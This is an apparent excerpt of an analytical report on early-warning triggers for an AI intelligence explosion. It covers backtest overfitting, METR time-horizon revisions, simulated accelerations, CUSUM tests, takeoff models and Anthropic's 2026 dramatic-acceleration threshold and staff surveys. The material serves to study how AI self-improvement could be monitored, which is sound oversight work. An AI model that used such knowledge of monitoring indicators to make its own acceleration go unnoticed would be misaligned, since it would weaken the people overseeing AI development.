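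In finance, testing thousands of strategies on the same price history and picking the best can lead to backtest overfitting. The more strategies a trader tries, the better the winner looks, even if none of them works. If the measured profits of 100 independent strategies are pure noise, the best will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, and with 1,000 strategies it will be about 3.2 above. The winner's expected profit on new data is still zero, so its past performance means little unless the trader also reports how many strategies were tested.

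The same can happen with AI triggers. If 100 useless triggers each fire at random in 10% of quarters, about 19 of them will not fire in any of the 16 quarters from 2023 through 2026 (0.9¹⁶ = 0.185) and will appear to have a perfect record. If the analyst instead believes that AI began to accelerate its own development at the end of 2026, and looks for a trigger that fires only in the last quarter, about two of the 100 will fit by luck, or about ten if the analyst tries 500.

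An analyst can easily reach such numbers without meaning to. Epoch AI compared eight curves on data prepared in four ways and measured prediction errors over five periods, which makes 160 combinations for each metric. Choosing weights multiplies the options further. If an analyst gives each of seven indicators a weight of 0, 1 or 2, there are 2,187 sets of weights to try on a history with one clear acceleration.

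The simplest remedy is to set the rule in advance. Epoch AI decided beforehand that errors over the six months after each cut-off would be its main measure, so it could not pick whichever period favoured a particular curve. An agency could go further and publish its complete trigger now, then test it on data from 2027 onwards. It could not tune the trigger to data that don't exist yet, but the first useful results would take years.

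Another remedy is to hold back part of the data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did this when they tested new ways of calculating METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They divided the tasks into five parts, fitted each method to four and scored its predictions on the fifth. They kept similar tasks in the same part, because a method could otherwise do well on a held-back task by having been fitted to a near copy. Their test shows how well a method predicts results on new tasks. To test a trigger, an analyst would instead have to hold back whole periods of time, keeping neighbouring quarters together for the same reason. Holding back 2025 and 2026 would leave only eight quarters since the start of 2023 for choosing the rule. The held-back years would also be a fair test only once, because an analyst who adjusts the rule after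 seeing the result has begun to tune it to those years.

An analyst who has tried many rules can at least correct for the number tried. For 100 rules, dividing the 5% in the formula by 100, to 0.05%, makes the bound hold for all of them at once. The upper bound for a rule with no false alarms in 32 quarters then rises from 9% to 21%, and with 16 quarters from 17% to 38%.

### Acceleration on which scale?

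Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the unit. Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months:

| Year | Time horizon in hours | Rise in hours | Rise in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 24.6 | 1.7 |

Measured in hours, each year's gain is 3.3 times the previous one, so a trigger that fires when the yearly gain doubles would fire every year. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the same progress is a constant gain each year, and the trigger would never fire.

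Some critics conclude that AI capability has no natural unit. Even hours, which may seem natural, give an odd result. METR's time horizon is about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released three months later. Measured in hours, AI progressed more in those three months than in all the years before them. A logarithmic scale avoids this result, but using one is still a choice.

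The ECI involves a similar choice. Ho and colleagues point out that their data fit equally well if all the capabilities and difficulties shift by a constant or stretch by a common factor (with the benchmark slopes adjusted to match). Neither change affects the ratio of the growth rates before and after a break, because a shift leaves both rates unchanged and a stretch multiplies them equally. But the distances between models also depend on the assumption that scores follow the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, and another curve would space the models differently. The ECI's close match with METR's series doesn't show which spacing is right. In Ho and colleagues' conversion, the time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), where C is capability, so a steady rise in C corresponds to exponential growth in hours.

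Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, a period that includes the 2024 break.

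This problem may affect METR's published figures less than expected. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The published series may therefore be a good measure of ability even where it is a poor measure of task length. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same pattern. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement in ability could produce a huge jump in the horizon and a false alarm. If difficulty rose unusually steeply in that range, the horizon could grow slowly even during an intelligence explosion.

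The best reply to the critics is that a warning can work without a natural unit. A trigger's weight depends on how often it fires with and without an explosion, and both frequencies are well defined once an agency has fixed the scale. For example, the agency could adopt the logarithm of the time horizon and compare growth in 2027 with growth in 2025. The critics may still be right that this gives little information about "true" capability. An agency could avoid part of the problem by using a level as the trigger, such as a horizon above 100 hours. That trigger would fire at the same moment on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

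I think this reply works for false alarms but does not settle the sensitivity, because the agency still has to guess how fast an explosion would look on its chosen scale.

 It also has to keep the underlying tasks the same from year to year, which has proved difficult.

### Figures that change afterwards

In January 2026, METR revised its whole series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how the number of tasks grew from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Its figures for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early figures and higher late ones make the recent trend steeper:

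| Doubling time in days | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |
| Growth since 2024 relative to 2019–2025 | 1.8 times | 2.2 times |

A rule that raises an alarm when growth since 2024 reaches twice the long-run trend would have done so on the revised figures but not on the old ones, although the revision added no new models. An analyst who backtested the rule in 2026 might therefore conclude that it would have raised an alarm at the end of 2025, when an official using the figures available at the time would have calculated a ratio of only 1.8.

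METR considers the new tasks an improvement, and the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. These changes moved the published time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.8 hours to 5.3, and later to about 4.9.

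A backtest should use the figures that were available on each date. Economists keep dated copies of statistics such as national output for this purpose, and an AI agency could do the same with capability data. Commentary from the time can fill some of the gaps. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 so far and 210 days historically. The ratio of about 1.6 would trigger a 1.5-fold rule but is well short of a twofold one.

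Some errors affect the estimated growth rate much less than they affect individual models' time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate.

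An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel out. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. METR (2026) acknowledges that if those estimates are systematically wrong, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

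### When the measure runs out

METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This is near the limit of METR's tasks. Near that limit, the time horizon becomes extremely uncertain because the model fails too few tasks, rather than levelling off as a benchmark score does.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) describes the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would make the new model slightly worse than the old one, while the high end would mean the horizon had doubled every 17 days. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, but a range like this is still too wide to be much use for a growth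 trigger. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. From GPT-5.2's 6 hours, a rise to 8 would be slightly slower than the usual doubling every four months, while a rise to 20 would be more than three times as fast.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it. In November 2026, METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). New tasks extend the range of the measure, but they also change the series again. An agency would need to run the old and new tasks on the same models for a while to tell a change in AI from a change in the test.

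### No information about sensitivity

Better data could reduce all of these problems, but data from ordinary times would still reveal nothing about a trigger's sensitivity. If a trigger with false alarm rate f fires in 3 of 30 independent ordinary quarters, the probability of that record is proportional to

f³ × (1 − f)²⁷

The sensitivity does not appear in the formula, so an analyst who began by treating every sensitivity from 0 to 100% as equally likely would still do so after 30 or 3,000 quarters.

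An indicator's past behaviour may be a poor guide to its sensitivity, because the mechanism of progress may change when an explosion begins. Past gains have been largest on tasks that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. If an explosion started when models became good at the kind of judgement this work requires, an index of programming and mathematics might show little change at first. The false alarm rate might change too, since ordinary progress could become more erratic as companies try new training methods.

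Past data also don't show what shape the growth would take. METR's note on limitations says the time horizon will probably start to grow faster than exponentially at some point, but there is little data on how much faster. In one well-known forecasting model, changing this assumption alone moves the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

### Milder accelerations as stand-ins

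A defender of backtests could reply that milder accelerations are informative because a trigger that detects a modest speed-up should also detect an explosion, which should produce a larger signal.

The 2024 acceleration partly supports this argument. It showed that the ECI responds to a real change in pace, and that pretraining loss can fail to reflect one that comes from reinforcement learning. Both are good reasons to adjust the assumed sensitivities. But the 2024 acceleration would not meet Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which, as Cotra describes it, requires that the speed-up plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computation or other inputs. Its effects also appeared quickly in public models, whereas a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep its best models to itself.

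A larger acceleration is not always easier to detect, either. METR's tasks could measure a rise in time horizon from 1 hour to 5, but not one from 12 hours to 500. When an indicator is close to its ceiling, its success in detecting a mild acceleration is weak evidence that it would detect a strong one.

The speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 is a closer match. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Part of the evidence for the speed-up is the ECI itself, so counting the episode as a success for an ECI trigger would be circular. Other indicators could be checked against the episode more fairly, but outsiders can't easily do this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence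 that METR found most informative.

An analyst could still count a stand-in as a fraction of a real case. If every sensitivity is again assumed equally likely at the start, the average sensitivity is 50%, and detecting one explosion would raise it to 67%. If a mild acceleration counts as 0.3 of an explosion, detecting one would raise the average to 57%, and detecting ten would raise it to 80%. The 0.3 is a judgement, like the decision at Campi Flegrei to give the worldwide eruption rate the weight of one observation. The public record contains only one or two possible stand-ins, so an analyst who wants ten will have to simulate them.

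## Tests on simulated accelerations

In a simulation, the analyst decides when progress accelerates and by how much, then generates the data that such an acceleration would produce. By counting how often a trigger fires across a thousand runs, the analyst can estimate its detection rate, which can't be measured from history because no intelligence explosion has occurred. Runs without an acceleration give a false alarm rate. These rates help to set the weights only if a real explosion would look similar to the simulated ones.

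### A simulated break in the trend

Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated accelerations. In one set-up, capability rises steadily from 2020 to the start of 2027, then two, four or eight times as fast until 2030. The simulation places 600 models at random dates along this trend and adds random noise to each model's capability. It creates 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty keeps rising at the original pace. It then tests each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks, using the ECI's S-shaped curve to turn the gap between capability and difficulty into a score, and discards scores below 5% or above 95%.

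The detection method receives only the scores. It estimates the models' capabilities from them, then applies the same two-line fit and slope-ratio rule that Ho and colleagues used on the real data.

The method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months when noise was at its baseline level and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. When Ho and colleagues raised it from half to four times the baseline, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a minority did (25% of models according to the main text, 10% according to the appendix). The size of the acceleration had little effect, with a fourfold one taking only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

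Noise can hide an acceleration. If progress doubles from its historical pace of 0.55 capability units a year, it adds an extra 0.14 units in three months. In the paper's example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the extra progress stands out. With four times as much noise, the standard deviation is 0.20, and the extra progress is smaller than the typical error for a single model.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the observation window. This is probably largely because the second line is so short. With 600 models in ten years, only about 15 appear in any three months, few of them at the frontier, and one or two lucky results can double the slope. The false alarms also make the fast detections less impressive, because a method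 that so often detects an acceleration when there is none would have detected one in some of the accelerating runs anyway. This may be why the size of the acceleration made so little difference.

Suppose a regulator uses this method, starts from a 5% probability that an explosion is under way, and assumes a sensitivity of 90%. Out of 1,000 such situations, 50 are explosions, and the trigger fires in 45 of them. It also fires in 361 of the other 950. The trigger is therefore correct in 45 of the 406 cases where it fires, or 11%.

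| False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Weight if it fires | Probability after firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 6.4 | 1.9 | 25% |
| 38% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 11% |
| 54% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 8% |

Even perfect sensitivity would raise the 11% only to 12%. The absence of an alarm would be stronger evidence than an alarm, with a weight of −1.8, but that figure depends entirely on the assumed 90% sensitivity. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for investigation.

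The simulation also simplifies real data. Ho and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution, although three of the four statistical tests they ran on the real errors rejected normality. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration might build up gradually instead of starting at a single break. Most importantly, the simulation does not model AI doing research. A new training method that doubled the pace would produce the same data, so the experiment measures sensitivity to a change of slope, whatever its cause.

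### Looking for rising acceleration

Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, simulated a pattern closer to an explosion, in which the acceleration itself keeps increasing. He calls this a jolt and defines it as a positive third derivative of capability with respect to time. (The first derivative is the speed of progress and the second is its acceleration.) He generated artificial series with exponential, S-shaped and jolting growth, smoothed them, and applied a detector that considers the size, shape and duration of the estimated jolt. The last two columns here follow from his results and a 5% prior:

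| Noise | Sensitivity | False positives | Likelihood ratio | Probability after firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 19 | 50% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% | 11.5 | 38% |
| High | 85% | 15% | 5.7 | 23% |

These figures are much better than Ho and colleagues', but the paper describes the noise only as low, medium or high, so it is hard to tell which row AI data would resemble. Noise is a particular problem for third derivatives because the simplest estimate combines four successive measurements with the multipliers 1, −3, 3 and −1, which makes independent errors about 4.5 times (√20) as large. Orban stresses that his method still needs testing on real data, and that long, consistent series are hard to obtain.

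The choice of scale causes trouble here too. Exponential growth always has a positive third derivative, so a time horizon measured in hours would be in a permanent jolt even if its doubling time never changed. Orban acknowledges that a jolt does not guarantee shorter doubling times. He also defines a version without units,

J = C‴ × C / (C′ × C″)

where C is capability and each prime marks one more derivative. For exponential growth J is exactly 1, however fast the growth. For a simple hyperbola, it is 3. A trigger could therefore look for values above 1, provided the data were good enough to estimate J.

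### Sequential tests

Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest that sequential testing might make it more reliable. Refitting two lines every month creates a new chance of a false alarm each time, and sequential tests are designed to account for this repeated checking.

The best-known example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains. After each new reading x, the analyst updates a running total:

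S = max(0, S + x − k)

x is the distance of the reading from its ordinary average, in standard deviations. The allowance k pulls the total S back towards zero in ordinary times, and S never goes below zero. The trigger fires when S exceeds the alarm level h.

Suppose a capability index has grown by an average of 4 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The analyst sets k at 0.5 and h at 2.225.

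| Quarter | Growth in points | x | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The trigger fires in the sixth quarter, although no quarter is more than two standard deviations above the average. An h of 2.225 gives one false alarm every 50 quarters on average, or every twelve and a half years. Raising h to 3.502 would reduce this to one every 200 quarters. The analyst can choose either value without any record of past explosions, because the calculation depends only on how the index behaves in ordinary times.

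Engineers already estimate baselines from data recorded before the events they want to detect. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) applies a CUSUM to electricity data to detect when several AI data centres draw power in step. Its baseline can come from the start-up period, before the centres begin training models. But its alarm level comes from a score that depends partly on correctly detected episodes, and an analyst of intelligence explosions has no past explosions to detect.

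The allowance k requires an assumption about explosions as well. Bourazas explains that the best k is half the change the analyst wants to catch, measured in standard deviations. If that change is δ and the readings follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a single reading is

δ × (x − δ/2)

This is the weight of that reading, so a CUSUM with k = δ/2 is adding up weights (divided by δ) and starting again whenever their total turns negative. The weight depends on how fast the analyst expects the index to grow during an explosion:

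| Assumed growth in an explosion | k | Weight of a 6-point quarter | Weight of an 8-point quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points a quarter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 points a quarter | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 points a quarter | 2 | −4 | 0 |

A quarter with 6 points of growth is weak evidence for a mild acceleration and strong evidence against a tripling of the pace. An analyst who doesn't know how large an acceleration to expect could run several CUSUMs with different allowances, but each extra test adds false alarms unless they raise the alarm levels.

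The example test is also slow. By Bourazas's formula, it takes about five quarters on average to detect a rise from 4 points a quarter to 6, and about two quarters to detect a rise to 8. The interval between false alarms is also unreliable, because calculating it requires assuming that the analyst knows the ordinary average exactly. An average estimated from 16 independent quarters has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations. If the true average is higher than the estimate by that much, a false alarm comes every 22 quarters instead of every 50.

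Correlation between successive readings does even more damage. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 shortens the average interval between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and apply the CUSUM to what the model leaves unexplained. The problem arises in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which applied a CUSUM to past results on four AI benchmarks. It found a significant change in early 2024 in how the scores vary together, close to the April break in the pace of progress, but cautions that each value in its series shares nearly all its data with the one before.

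### Takeoff models as a source of episodes

To simulate an explosion and not just a bend in a line, an analyst needs a model of what causes it. Takeoff models are sets of equations for how progress changes as AI takes over AI research. Forethought, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have all built them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses one of the simplest:

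dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to software quality. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

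The paper works through a case where λ − β is 0.39. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

To fit weights with such a model, an analyst would draw many values for the uncertain exponents and run the model once for each. The analyst would then convert software quality into what an observer would measure, including noise, benchmark ceilings and publication delays, and count how often each trigger fires in the runs that explode. Runs that speed up and then fizzle, a possibility that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also discusses, would serve as simulated near misses for estimating the false alarm rate.

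The results depend on which values the analyst draws. Take a trigger that fires if the growth rate of software doubles within a year of full automation, and leave out measurement problems. With λ − β at 0.39, the growth rate doubles after about nine months, so the trigger fires. With λ − β at 0.1, each doubling of software takes 93% as long as the last and the growth rate needs almost three years to double, so the trigger stays silent for the first year. Both runs are self-sustaining accelerations. If the false alarm rate is 10%, the mix of runs determines the weight:

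| Share of runs with λ − β = 0.39 | Sensitivity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.7 |

A million runs would estimate these sensitivities very precisely, but they would not show which mix is right.

### Diminishing returns and scarce computation

Existing evidence allows a wide range of mixes. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The paper cites estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. For AI software as a whole, it quotes an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%.

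They are more confident about feedback through hardware, giving about 65% for AI that designs better chips and 80% for AI and robots that build more of them. The type of feedback affects the weights because it changes which indicators would move. Compute efficiency should improve rapidly in an explosion driven by software but might barely change in one driven by chip factories.

Limited computation is the other major assumption. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether research labour can substitute for computing power, or whether ideas always need expensive experiments. A standard economic formula for combining two inputs shows how much depends on this. Suppose that labour and computation start out equally important, and that automation multiplies labour by 100 while computation stays fixed:

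| How easily labour replaces computation | Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 2 | 30-fold |
| Moderately | 1 | 10-fold |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2-fold |

An analyst who assumed easy substitution would simulate steep explosions that almost any growth trigger could detect. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, there would be fewer explosions and many would start slowly, so the same trigger would get a lower weight. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by Epoch AI, points out that conventional models assume enough researchers can always produce the desired pace of progress, although there may be a limit to how much research can usefully proceed at once.

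For an early warning, the period before full automation matters most. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, published by Open Philanthropy, simulates the transition from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them, and its median estimate for that transition was three years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats people as the bottleneck. If AI automates a fraction f of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies the human labour on each remaining task by 1/(1 − f). This factor is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, although diminishing returns reduce its effect on progress. In this model, a trigger set at 50% automation would fire long before most of the speed-up arrived.

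The AI Futures Project's earlier models, made for the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed larger speed-ups before full automation than its *AI Futures Model* (2025) does. This is a major reason why the newer model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later. Three months after releasing it, the project reported that one of its forecasters had moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's revised time horizon series. Weights fitted to the model would have to change with each update. Testing a time horizon trigger on these simulations would also be partly circular, because time horizon data helped to shape the model.

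### Comparing rival models

Running the same trigger through several takeoff models would show how much its weight depends on such assumptions. If every model gave the trigger a sensitivity of 70% to 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, its weight would stay between 1.9 and 2.1, and the dispute over bottlenecks would hardly matter for that indicator. If the models gave very different weights, a regulator would need to see each weight and the assumption behind the difference.

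The comparison would be most informative with models that represent different mechanisms. Epoch AI's GATE, which Greenblatt reviewed, models how earnings from AI automation fund new chip factories. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting improvement in research. It defines a reproduction number R, similar to the one for epidemics, as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next.

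In Burtsev's model, more chips or staff can speed up progress without this self-amplification, because R can stay below 1. R can also pass 1 before anyone can see an acceleration. The delay before improvements feed back limits how fast a deviation from the trend can grow. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the deviation needs at least 1.9 years to double, so a trigger based on growth would rarely catch such a process in its first few quarters. Burtsev would therefore estimate the feedback and the rising difficulty directly, over several development cycles.

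Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a rough estimate of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional ECI point raises the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they calculate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is rising. They stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. The gap between 9% and 15% could serve as an indicator, although it would have the same problems as the self-reported speed-ups used to calculate it.

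Agreement between models would be weaker evidence if they shared basic assumptions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that Forethought and the AI Futures Project both build on the same type of growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. This type measures research in units of efficiency, so it doesn't distinguish AI that does the same tasks more efficiently from AI that can do new ones. If that distinction matters, both groups' models could give an indicator the same wrong weight.

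No published study appears to have fitted trigger weights to the runs of a takeoff model, or compared the weights that rival models imply. Burtsev comes closest, by simulating how different assumptions change the path of progress and identifying measurements that could distinguish those assumptions. The models' equations are public, so running them would be relatively easy. It would be harder to work out what a staff survey or a capability index would show at each stage of a simulated explosion, and AI companies hold most of the data needed.

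## Observation inside one company: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic let outside evaluators examine some of its internal data in 2026. It also had a written threshold for dramatic acceleration, so its experience shows what happens when people apply such a threshold to real measurements.

### The threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated R&D in two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five). The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

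- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the rate it would expect, and also twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra computation or a general rise in productivity.
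- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would make it 81-fold. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity is different, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

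The definition does not specify an index or a formula for the growth rate, and words such as "plausible" leave room for judgement. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February, then revised this threshold in April, after readers found the wording unclear, and again in July. The July revision covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and still does, but would now rise by only 7 without AI. AI has more than doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise be, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because progress is no faster than before. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

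Crossing the threshold would not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans stronger security, close monitoring of its internal AI work and external review of its risk reports. It promises to delay development as needed only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model.

### The February report and its staff survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

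In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

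In effect, METR gave the survey a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low because it had better evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and more indicators that would change early.

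### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

By the time METR published this review, Anthropic had a stronger model. The company's capability index, AECI, had risen along a nearly straight line until Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as "a striking leap" on many benchmarks. Anthropic fitted two lines to the index and tried different places for the break. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a commentary on the system card, gives the results:

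| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

A twofold rule would fire with the later break but not the earlier one. The later break leaves only the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview for estimating the new slope, so its ratio depends almost entirely on one new model. *Section 2*, a guide to the system card, adds that the error bars were large and that most benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview.

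Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people responsible said in interviews with the company that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes another reason for caution: some staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions in the first weeks of internal use, but these claims did not hold up when Anthropic looked into them.

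In an informal poll with 130 responses, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. It explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that such a gain would be worth as much to the company as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the normal speed.

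Even a correct answer to the poll would not show how fast AI was progressing. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, and that doubling the pace would require a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. If progress depends on a fixed power of staff productivity, Anthropic's estimate means that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3, while Greenblatt's means that a gain of only about 5.6 times would double the pace. An analyst using the poll as an indicator would therefore set very different alarm levels depending on which estimate they accepted.

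The bend did not look permanent that spring, because Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and considered the results consistent with roughly on-trend progress, though the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

### Eight times as much code

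Anthropic also reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the figure implies more than a twofold gain per researcher. (Some of his colleagues disagree.) He begins with a standard economic formula for combining two kinds of work:

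U = M^β

U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, M is the factor by which their code output rises, and β is the share of working time researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, an eightfold increase in code multiplies total output by √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI does not help with any other work and that a line of code is as useful as before.

Kwa then varied the assumptions:

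| Assumption | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|
| Half of time spent coding, all code equally useful | 2.8 |
| Code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other | 2.75 to 2.91 |
| AI speeds up high-stakes code less than low-stakes code | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, with AI code 1.83 times as long for the same function | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| As in the first row, but AI also speeds up other work by 1.3 | 3.2 |

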